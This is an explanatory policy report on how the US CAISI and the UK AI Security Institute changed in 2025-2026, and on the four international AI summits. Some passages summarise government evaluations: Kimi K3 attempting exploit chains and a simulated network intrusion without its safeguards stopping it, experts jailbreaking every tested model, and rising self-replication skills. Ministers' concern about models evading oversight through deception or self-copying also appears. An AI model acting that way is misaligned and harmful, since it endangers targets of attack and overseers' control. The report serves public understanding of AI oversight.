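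One reasonable objection to appointing Burns was that he would have had to judge his former employer's models. But The Hill attributed Burns's removal to his ties with a company that had clashed with the administration, according to PYMNTS' *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). Burns had held the job too briefly to publish an unwelcome finding, so the White House was not punishing him for a test result. Still, later directors could see that they might lose the job for reasons unrelated to their work.

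Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned on 20 July, three months after his selection. Commerce confirmed the resignation but gave no reason, and The Hill reported that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, later asked in a letter why the White House had "ousted" both men. There is good evidence that Burns was ousted but little that Fall was, and Khanna wrote elsewhere in the letter that Fall had resigned. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of CAISI while continuing to run NIST.

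### Who stopped the public reports?

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. One of them was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre would keep testing models and sharing results inside the government.

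Nearly everything written since about an order to stop publishing is based on the Journal's story. According to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026), the Journal relied on multiple people familiar with the matter. Members of Congress cited the Journal in their letters but added no evidence of their own. When the Journal asked the White House about the order, a spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied it, saying that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

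The Journal was probably right about the central fact. It had several sources and named one of the officials, and five months later the Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. But the instruction is not public, and nobody outside the government knows its exact scope.

The reason for the pause is even less certain. The Journal linked it to fears that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. It also described rivalry within the administration. Executive Order 14409 had given the NSA and other agencies a classified testing process, which some officials thought duplicated CAISI's existing work. The Journal called the order a win for Cairncross and for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Secrecy and rivalry between agencies could both have contributed, but no official explanation has settled the matter.

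The halt was only partial. On 17 July CAISI (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run on their own machines. The full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), rates the model's overall ability as similar to that of an American model released about six months before it. In cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched an American model only about four months older.

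Six days later the institute and its British counterpart published their results on another Chinese model, Kimi K3, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave the model 41 recent weaknesses in the software that runs web programs inside Google's Chrome browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached it in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

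The evaluators also had Kimi attack a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker, so completing the attack does not prove that a model could break into a well-protected company. But Kimi's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and Moonshot was about to let anyone download the model.

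NIST's list of the centre's work also includes an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. The Associated Press was therefore too broad in stating that the centre had stopped publishing its research. After June, the centre kept publishing evaluations of Chinese models, even on hacking, the subject that supposedly made publication dangerous.

Security could explain that pattern. People can download and test the Chinese models, so a public assessment gives attackers little new information. Results on an unreleased American model might show them where to look for weaknesses, and could also reveal a company's secrets. But commercial favouritism would produce much the same pattern, and the agency could briefly state that a particular American model had weak safeguards without explaining how to attack it.

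Khanna (2026) raised a different omission in August. CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing findings about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the Action Plan had asked for such findings. CAISI's 1 May page on DeepSeek V4 already had none, so the change seems to have begun before the reported order in June. The change is also hard to explain simply as promotion, since evidence of Chinese censorship would have helped American companies sell their products.

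In June the Republican senator Ted Budd had asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible. He argued in *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026) that public results help American researchers and warn businesses about insecure Chinese models. His case for openness was partly promotional, which shows that people who want American AI to succeed do not always prefer secrecy.

The administration also kept the rules for the new testing process private. In September it reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued under the freedom of information law. Despite that agreement, Cairncross's office later declined to produce key documents about the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

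### A $10 million budget and a bill to make it permanent

Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, about an eighth of the UK institute's annual budget, although the United States has far more of the leading AI companies. If each employee cost $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, the full $10 million would support 40 people and leave nothing for computing. They would have to cover five major American developers, the best Chinese models and the centre's work on standards.

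The centre's small budget limits what it can do without help from other agencies or the companies it tests. The figure alone does not show that the budget was cut, nor is it evidence of drift. NIST has expanded AI testing elsewhere, and in July it announced a separate programme that grades models on data unavailable to their developers (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the centre in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and change the centre's name to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, said $20 million was not enough and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew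 the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's cap on the number of specialist technical staff.

Authorising money only permits Congress to spend it later, and a committee vote does not change the law. If the bill passed, a commerce secretary could no longer abolish or redefine the centre by announcement. The bill would not by itself guarantee the director's job or the right to publish, which were the centre's weakest points in 2026.

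OpenAI also called for a stronger and better-funded centre. This could be a sign of capture, since companies may prefer a friendly voluntary tester to a regulator that can refuse permission. But a developer can also benefit when government specialists find dangerous faults before attackers do. A company's support is consistent with either motive, so the better test of capture is whether the centre will publish a finding that the company dislikes.

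### CAISSI and the White House

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered that "Super Intelligence" replace "artificial intelligence". NIST had updated its general web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), by the following day. Under the order, CAISI soon became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name put "innovation" before "standards" and did not include the word "security" from the House bill.

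The 2026 renaming seems to have changed little except the name. Lutnick's 2025 announcement came with a list of new duties, so it is much better evidence of a changed purpose than the 2026 name is.

On 28 October the company Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from a partnership it had announced with the institute in February 2025. The partnership had continued through both renamings. DualChem has 600 chemistry questions that could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose, such as how to carry out a particular synthesis. It is meant to measure how much a model would help a novice and whether the model recognises the danger.

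Scale tested about 30 advanced models. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 per cent, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Models often identified a question as potentially dangerous but answered it anyway. The researchers had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship.

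The government had chosen chemistry as the subject, so the centre was still working on one of the dangers that Lutnick had kept in its mandate. DualChem also shows how the centre can work on a small budget. Scale had the capacity to build the test, and the government supplied expertise on the risks. But Scale, which earns some of its income from testing AI, announced the results. The government still has to decide what they mean and whether to act on them.

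On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cites two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics feared that political appointees might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

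Closeness to the president could also help CAISI. The centre had little say in the new cyber tests, and the White House did not name it among the agencies developing Gold Eagle when it announced this clearinghouse for software weaknesses. A direct connection to the people making decisions might bring a neglected office money and influence, and its warnings might reach them sooner.

The IAEA recommends that nuclear regulators have a direct line to the top of government and be protected from people whose job is to promote the technology. An informal arrangement offers no such protection, because no public rule governs who can see a result first or ask for changes. The centre's acting director was also running NIST, so the centre had no full-time head to resist such a request.

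The centre continued to work on public guidance. By early December it had issued draft practices for measuring how much AI helps people do tasks they could not manage alone, and was accepting comments until 22 February 2027. It had also written advice on preparing for incidents during the training and testing of AI systems, a risk that several companies had encountered that summer.

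## The UK AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute

Britain's institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team of researchers that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up in 2023 with an initial £100 million. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired the taskforce and stayed on when it became the AI Safety Institute that November. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* warned that advanced AI could disrupt labour markets, concentrate power, or help people threaten international security. The institute planned to test models for dangerous capabilities, weak safeguards and loss of human control, and for effects on society such as biased answers.

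The institute was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No statute gave it any powers, so it could test an unreleased model only if the developer agreed. Unlike the AEC, it had no legal duty to promote anything, but it answered to a minister who wanted the technology industry to grow and AI companies to invest in Britain.

By May 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to its *Fourth progress report*. It had also published results on models already in public use, covering cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems (models that can act with little human supervision).

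### The announcement of 14 February 2025

Labour won the general election of July 2024 and kept the institute. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it would concentrate on the dangers of chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

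Kyle said in the same release that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said its focus had been on security from the start. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* instead described "a significant shift in the institute's mission". Taken literally, Kyle's claim was wrong, because he was also announcing a new team and ruling out a subject that the institute had originally planned to study. But the institute was already testing for most of the dangers he named.

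The press release did not mention loss of human control. Kyle addressed the subject ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain must not ignore these risks. He added that other parts of his department would deal with bias, for example through a programme supporting work against discrimination. He told both houses in a written statement the same day that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

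### A growth deal with a company under test

The February press release also announced an agreement between the government and Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, to explore how AI could improve public services and speed up scientific research. Ministers wanted similar agreements with other leading developers to raise productivity and growth. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he looked forward to finding ways for government agencies to use Claude, and promised to keep working with the institute on evaluations.

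The government's Sovereign AI unit made this agreement, not the institute, but both answered to Kyle. If the testers had found that Claude's safeguards were easy to defeat just as ministers were preparing to put Claude into a public service, publishing the result would have embarrassed Kyle as well as the company. He would have had a reason to ask for a delay.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, responded to the renaming by arguing that safety evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships". A separate unit gave the testers some insulation, though an independent agency would have given them more. The agreement is evidence of a conflict of interest in the department, but it does not show that anyone changed a test result.

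### What the institute did under its new name

By autumn 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff, over three times as many as in May 2024, though some of that growth may have come before the renaming. Its annual budget was far larger than the American centre's. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that in September 2026 a Cabinet Office spokesperson called the institute the best-funded of its kind in the world. The institute could still have cut particular kinds of safety research, so its choice of research is better evidence than its budget.

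In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for research into making AI systems behave as people intend. The institute would have had little reason to fund this work if it were interested only in hackers and criminals. Anthropic and Amazon also contributed, which gave researchers more money but brought the institute closer to companies whose models it might have to criticise.

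In December 2025 the institute published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of tests in fields that included cyber, chemistry and biology. One measure was how long the institute's experts needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. Computer Weekly reported that this time rose from minutes to several hours over multiple generations of models. In one comparison of two models released six months apart, the experts needed about ten minutes for one and more than seven hours for the other.

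That is an improvement, because a longer search puts off casual attackers and gives a company more chances to notice them. But the experts eventually got past the safeguards of every system they tested, and protection varied between companies, as CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* also noted. The search time is also a limited measure of protection, because once one person has spent the seven hours and published the jailbreak, anyone can reuse it until the developer blocks it.

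The institute also measured skills that a model would need to copy itself onto other computers without permission. Success rates in simplified tests rose from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025. These tests do not show that a model would try to escape or could do so against real defences. The institute was still studying loss of control ten months after it dropped "safety" from its name.

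The institute also kept some of its work on society. Jennings-Trace explained in *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* that "safety" had also covered misinformation from chatbots and the wider social effects of AI. Yet the institute later published a large experimental study in *Science* on how conversational AI changes people's opinions, so its retreat from social questions was narrower than the press coverage suggested.

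In 2026 Anthropic gave the institute early access to its Mythos models (Cavanaugh and Singer, *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, 2026). No other body outside the United States had this access. The institute found Mythos substantially better at offensive hacking than any model it had tested before. In April, ministers sent British business leaders an open letter about the danger (techUK, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, 2026).

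The testers also measured how far open-weight models were behind closed ones, which developers keep on their own computers, by counting the months between the releases of models that performed about equally well on cyber tasks. Two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were four to seven months behind, according to the AI Security Institute. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The gap matters because a closed model's developer can monitor users and block attacks, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its safeguards. Defenders now have less time to prepare before an open-weight model catches up.

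Unlike the American centre, the British institute kept publishing findings about leading American models. Anthropic had some reason to welcome the Mythos result, however, because it confirmed how capable the company's product was. The finding that every tested system had safeguards that could be broken is better evidence of the institute's independence.

The institute's most pointed public warning was *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote on 29 November, after Burnham had become prime minister in July. They reported that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that AI that improves itself without human involvement had come much closer in recent months. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to control it. They saw "no reliable evidence"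 that existing safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day and made it public. Kyle's claim that the work would not change is fairly accurate for the institute's research on severe risks, but it is wrong about bias and leaves out the new work on crime.

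### Narrowing is not the same as promotion

An institute can narrow the subjects it studies without starting to promote AI, and can promote AI without narrowing its subjects, though commentators often treat the two as one change. An institute that tested only for biological weapons and published alarming results about every large developer would be narrow but not promotional. One that produced reassuring reports on bias, weapons and jobs to help companies find customers would be promoting AI while covering a broad range of subjects.

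Dropping bias narrowed the institute's work, which matters to people whom a biased system turns down for a job. The value of Kyle's assurance that other officials would handle the subject depends on their work. But the pressure to concentrate on security predated the Labour government. According to ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*, a House of Lords committee in early 2024 called the government's "apocalyptic concerns" exaggerated and asked for more attention to near-term dangers such as cyber-attacks and child sexual exploitation. Kyle's list a year later included both.

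The Lords committee also worried that too much caution would make Britain miss an AI "goldrush", so some of the support for narrowing the institute's focus came from people who wanted faster growth. Following the committee's advice completely would have meant less work on loss of control, but the institute put new money into alignment.

Khlaaf objected to the institute's new security partners. The institute was going to work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, just as large AI companies were offering their models for military use. She argued that those models have weaknesses that hackers can exploit, and that enemies may be able to extract sensitive training data. She feared that superficial tests "under the banner of security" would be used to approve systems before they were ready.

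The government said the laboratory would help the institute judge whether a model's scientific abilities could also serve a harmful purpose. This is a sensible reason to work with defence scientists, who know more about chemical weapons than most AI researchers do. Kyle told Parliament that tests with the companies would show the government what new models could do, and that the institute would examine models from any country. None of this answers Khlaaf's demand for separation from industry, because the government got access to the models through the partnerships she distrusted.

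Most evidence of a turn towards promotion comes from ministers' statements rather than the institute's own work. In the 2025 press release, ministers said that a revitalised institute would raise public confidence in AI and "drive its uptake across the economy". A minister later presented the *Frontier AI Trends Report* as a way to unlock growth and better public services. Public confidence based on honest tests would be a benefit, but a government that expects testing to raise confidence may be less pleased with results that cause alarm.

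In July 2026 Burnham broke up the science department. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work. Responsibility for AI strategy and for getting public bodies to adopt AI moved there too. A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government, unrelated to the 2023 taskforce, would set overall strategy and pursue AI's opportunities for "growth, prosperity and public sector transformation". The institute, which tests AI, was now in the same department as the officials promoting its adoption, and both were close to the prime minister.

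For a time, Jade Leung worked on both safety and promotion, as the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. When she gave up both full-time roles in September 2026 for personal reasons, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked her for building the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages data centres. She became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Her expertise was useful in both jobs, but the arrangement went against the IAEA's advice to protect a safety body from people responsible for promotion.

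Being close to power has also helped the institute. The November letter reached Burnham on a Sunday, and he read from it to MPs the next day. Britain's commercial interest is also more complicated than the AEC's was. Cavanaugh and Singer write that an AI assurance industry, which sells testing and checking, has grown up around the institute and employs more than 12,500 people. Those firms gain if buyers demand rigorous tests, so promoting this industry could favour safety. But they may dislike a regulator that sets strict rules for testers.

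### The AI bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto pledged binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted by the blogger oliritchie in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* reports that, in government, ministers agreed that Britain needed such legislation, promised to consult on it shortly, and planned to establish the institute by statute. By November 2026, Britain still had no law on the most advanced models.

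The lack of legal powers became a practical problem that September, when the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. The reply did not make clear whether the institute had seen the Anthropic model. No British law required Anthropic to give the institute access.

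On 14 September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI bill. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, argued that no country had adequate law and that Britain should create a single AI regulator able to enforce its rules. The committee wanted protection throughout a system's life, including for people affected by decisions made with AI. Under this proposal, a different body would take up some of the questions about discrimination that the institute had put aside.

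In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concentrated on the most advanced models. They praised the institute but listed ten gaps in the law, including no legal right to examine models, no requirement to report serious incidents, and no power to stop a release. They pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. The committee based much of its argument on growth, because it believed that people and businesses would not adopt AI they did not trust.

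Parliament also had difficulty overseeing the institute. Liam Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, complained to the institute's director in September that it had left a request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute then offered a date when Parliament was not sitting. A statute could require the institute to report regularly to MPs.

More power could also damage the institute. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommended making it an independent technical body but not a regulator, because companies and researchers might trust it less if it could punish them. Engineers may indeed speak less freely to an inspector. Parliament could reduce this risk by giving the institute a right to test models and another body the power to act on the results. That would fill the gap exposed in September without asking the testers to decide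 what the public may use.

The government had not agreed on a bill. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that ministers were struggling to settle how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Burnham appeared before the MPs on 30 November and set out principles of human control, transparency, independent verification and wide benefit. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) put human control first and appealed to other nations to accept it.

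Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted an agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, and indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. Britain does not need a treaty to require companies that sell models there to let the institute test them. There is a case for settling the principles first, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and could respond to strict British rules by releasing their models elsewhere before Britain. But Burnham himself told MPs that the world could not wait until the G20 leaders' meeting in November 2027 to act.

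## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Burnham's appeal to other nations in November 2026 came three years after Britain held the first international summit on AI safety. Governments have since held three more, in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The summits' declarations are not legally binding, but each needed the consent of many governments, so together they are a useful record of what those governments were willing to say about AI in public.

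| Place and date | Official name | Signatories of the main declaration | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | 61 countries and regional bodies | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | 91 countries and international organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

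### Catastrophic harm and severe-risk thresholds

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), the governments at Bletchley Park agreed that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They attributed this danger to deliberate misuse and to failures of human control, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies based on them, but set no rules for companies. They also recommended a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation and supported helping developing countries, so growth and access were on the agenda from the start.

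On the second day, a smaller group made up of the leaders of ten countries and the EU met ten AI developers to discuss testing. China was not in this group, according to the chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (UK Government, 2023). The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later, which is why the Seoul figure in the table is so low.

In Seoul the leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" without ranking them. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU met the next day and described two kinds of severe risk in a statement published with *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024). A model might help terrorists or other non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons. It might also escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.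 The ministers planned to define thresholds at which such risks would be severe without mitigation, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

China signed neither Seoul text, though *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, notes that the Chinese company Zhipu AI joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments announced there. Sixteen developers promised to try to provoke their models into dangerous behaviour, to protect the models from theft, and to publish plans for managing severe risks before the Paris summit. Campaigners who tracked the commitments later found that six developers had fully met them, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). That is a poor result for promises made nine months earlier, but the voluntary pledge and its deadline did get at least some of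 the companies to publish a plan.

### Vance's argument in Paris

France hosted the third summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, compared with about 100 people at Bletchley Park. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, President Emmanuel Macron wanted to present AI as an opportunity and attract money to France's AI industry. He announced €109 billion of planned investment in France. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced €200 billion for Europe. A group of more than 60 companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of this, and the Commission was to add the other €50 billion.

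Vice-President JD Vance spoke on the second day. "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," he told the delegates, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), adding that he had come to talk about opportunity. He compared AI to the steam engine and argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. He said countries would win the AI future by building power plants and chip factories, not "by hand-wringing about safety".

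Vance also argued that safety rules protect large companies from competition. He claimed that the EU's data protection law left small firms with endless compliance costs or the risk of a huge fine, and that some had blocked European users to avoid the law. He said that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments should consider whether the rule would benefit the public or the company.

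This question raises a fair worry about regulatory capture, but it is a better argument for exempting small firms than for having no rules. A start-up would pay nothing under a rule that applied only to the most expensive models, and the ministers in Seoul had been discussing such models. The large companies in Paris were mostly not asking for regulation either, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted governments to enforce openness about companies' safety plans. CSIS reports that the companies with new safety plans did not present them at the event and used the stage to show new products.

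Vance's aims were openly commercial. He wanted American AI to be the "gold standard" worldwide, and warned that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. Executive Order 14179, which Trump had signed less than three weeks earlier, set out the same policy. Near the end, Vance added that concerns about safety would not all "go out the window", but that "focus matters", and he did not say which concerns should stay.

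### Two refusals for different reasons

The Paris declaration was called the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. Its signatories wanted AI to be safe and trustworthy, but most of the text was about access, jobs and the environment. They agreed to set up a platform for public-interest AI and a network of observatories to study AI's effect on work. China, France, India and dozens of others signed, but the United States and Britain did not.

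A British government spokesperson explained the refusal the same day, saying that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with national security, as BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported. Downing Street denied that it was following the Americans. Five months later, a minister repeated the explanation in a letter to a member of the House of Lords, adding that Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity (Twycross, 2025). Britain renamed its AI safety institute days after the summit, which fits this stated concern with security.

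The United States gave no formal reason for refusing to sign, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS reports that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. During the summit, *The Times* reported that they had also insisted on a text that did not mention existential risk, meaning danger to humanity's survival. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an essay by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the British defence think tank, repeats this report. If the report is right, the drafters removed the strongest warnings partly to satisfy the United States, which then refused to sign.

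Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, told Euronews (2025) that countries had not signed because the declaration was weak. His explanation fits what Britain said but not what the Americans reportedly wanted. Stronger language on catastrophic risk might have persuaded Britain to sign, but would have made the United States even less likely to do so. Wildeford, in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, lists Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines among the other Bletchley signatories that had not signed.

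Not everyone believed the British explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, told the BBC that it was hard to find anything in the statement that the government disagreed with. A trade body for British AI companies welcomed the refusal because it preserved the chance to work closely with American partners. A year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not mention national security and offers only voluntary guidance on governance. By the standard it had applied in Paris, Britain should have refused again. The United States also endorsed that declaration, so Britain's choices are consistent with following the American lead. But the government may have decided that refusing a second weak text would gain it nothing.

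### What the safety researchers lost

Many safety researchers had expected the Paris summit to continue the work of Bletchley and Seoul. The first full *International AI Safety Report*, written by about 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had come out about a week before the summit. It grew out of the Bletchley process and was meant to give governments a common account of the evidence. The Paris organisers gave it a side event in a back room, and Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls that companies' safety plans and new security threats came up only at hastily arranged meetings in hotels around the city.

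Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reports that Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for Macron, dismissed existential risks as "science fiction". Transformer obtained a draft of the summit's declaration before the meeting. Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, called its omission of catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign, but the final text was the same as the draft.

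Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement published by his company, Anthropic. He wanted governments to measure the risks of cyber-attacks, weapons and autonomous AI, with help from outside evaluators. But he also wanted them to keep democracies ahead and pay more attention to who controls the supply of chips. Anthropic would gain from some of these measures, so his criticism is weaker evidence than criticism from researchers without a commercial interest.

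The researchers' best evidence is the Seoul ministerial statement, which France, the United States and Britain all signed. The ministers had planned proposals on severe-risk thresholds for the Paris summit, but the Paris declaration contained none. A summit may choose a new subject, but these governments dropped work they had set themselves nine months earlier without explaining what had changed.

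### Growth and access in New Delhi

India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and organised it around seven themes, including skills, science, energy efficiency and access to computing power. It was the first summit in the series held in the Global South, and it ended with about $200 billion in investment pledges, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026). By 24 February, 91 countries and international organisations had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration (IANS, *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, 2026).

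*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) requires very little of its endorsers. They "take note of" a voluntary charter on spreading access to AI and a voluntary collection of successful uses that other countries can copy. The nearest thing to a safety measure is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared library of technical tools, benchmarks and advice. The endorsers also recognise the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". The declaration does not mention weapons, loss of control or thresholds.

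CEPA's *AI Summitry*, a commentary from a think tank focused on European policy, compares the declarations by searching for particular words and finds that the New Delhi text contains neither "risk" nor "safety". The Bletchley declaration uses "risk" 18 times, counting plurals and compounds such as "risk-based", and the Seoul leaders' declaration uses it four times. Word counts are a crude measure. The Seoul count, for example, leaves out the ministers' statement of the following day, which describes severe risks more precisely than anything agreed at Bletchley. The absence of both words from the New Delhi text is harder to dismiss, because the drafters had to avoid two of the most common words in AI policy.

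The mild wording made it easy for rivals to agree, and the United States, China and Russia all endorsed the declaration. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes that Trump's adviser Michael Kratsios told the same summit that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The declaration created no such governance, so the United States could still endorse it. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute said in remarks carried by Dawn that American support showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved" and did not meaningfully protect the public.

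The G7 had made the same change. Its leaders had earlier warned of global risks from AI, but in a later statement on AI and prosperity they worried mainly about power grids and about people missing out on the technology. Lawfare points out that they no longer mentioned deepfake fraud or AI-assisted biological threats.

### The case for a wider agenda

Most of the 91 endorsers in New Delhi have no company that builds leading AI models. Their governments can do little about how a Californian laboratory tests its next system, but they have to decide whether to use AI in schools and clinics, how to pay for the computing power, and what to do if AI replaces workers. A summit devoted to catastrophic risk gives them little to discuss except other countries' companies. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes India's aim as widening the discussion to economic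 growth, social inclusion and sustainability.

Some academics had welcomed the change of subject in Paris for a different reason. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit*, approved of the move away from talk of existential threats, though they thought the summit a missed opportunity in other ways. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris* argues that speculative dangers had always distracted governments from the harm that AI was already doing. By that reasoning Britain should have signed. The argument weakened in 2026, when government testers watched models carry out long attacks on simulated networks. Ó hÉigeartaigh found that speakers in Paris had little to say about present-day harms, so the critics of existential risk did not get what they wanted either.

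Over the four summits, governments also gave researchers and campaign groups more chances to take part. In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) credit these efforts with helping to bring equity and sovereignty into the discussions, but find that the groups' meaningful participation remained limited. Inviting more countries slows decisions. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) considers a core group of leading AI nations because a small group can reach agreement more easily.

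A summit is a forum with no duty or power to regulate, so a host that turns one into an investment fair is not neglecting a legal responsibility. India and France were entitled to seek investment, as trade ministers do at other international meetings.

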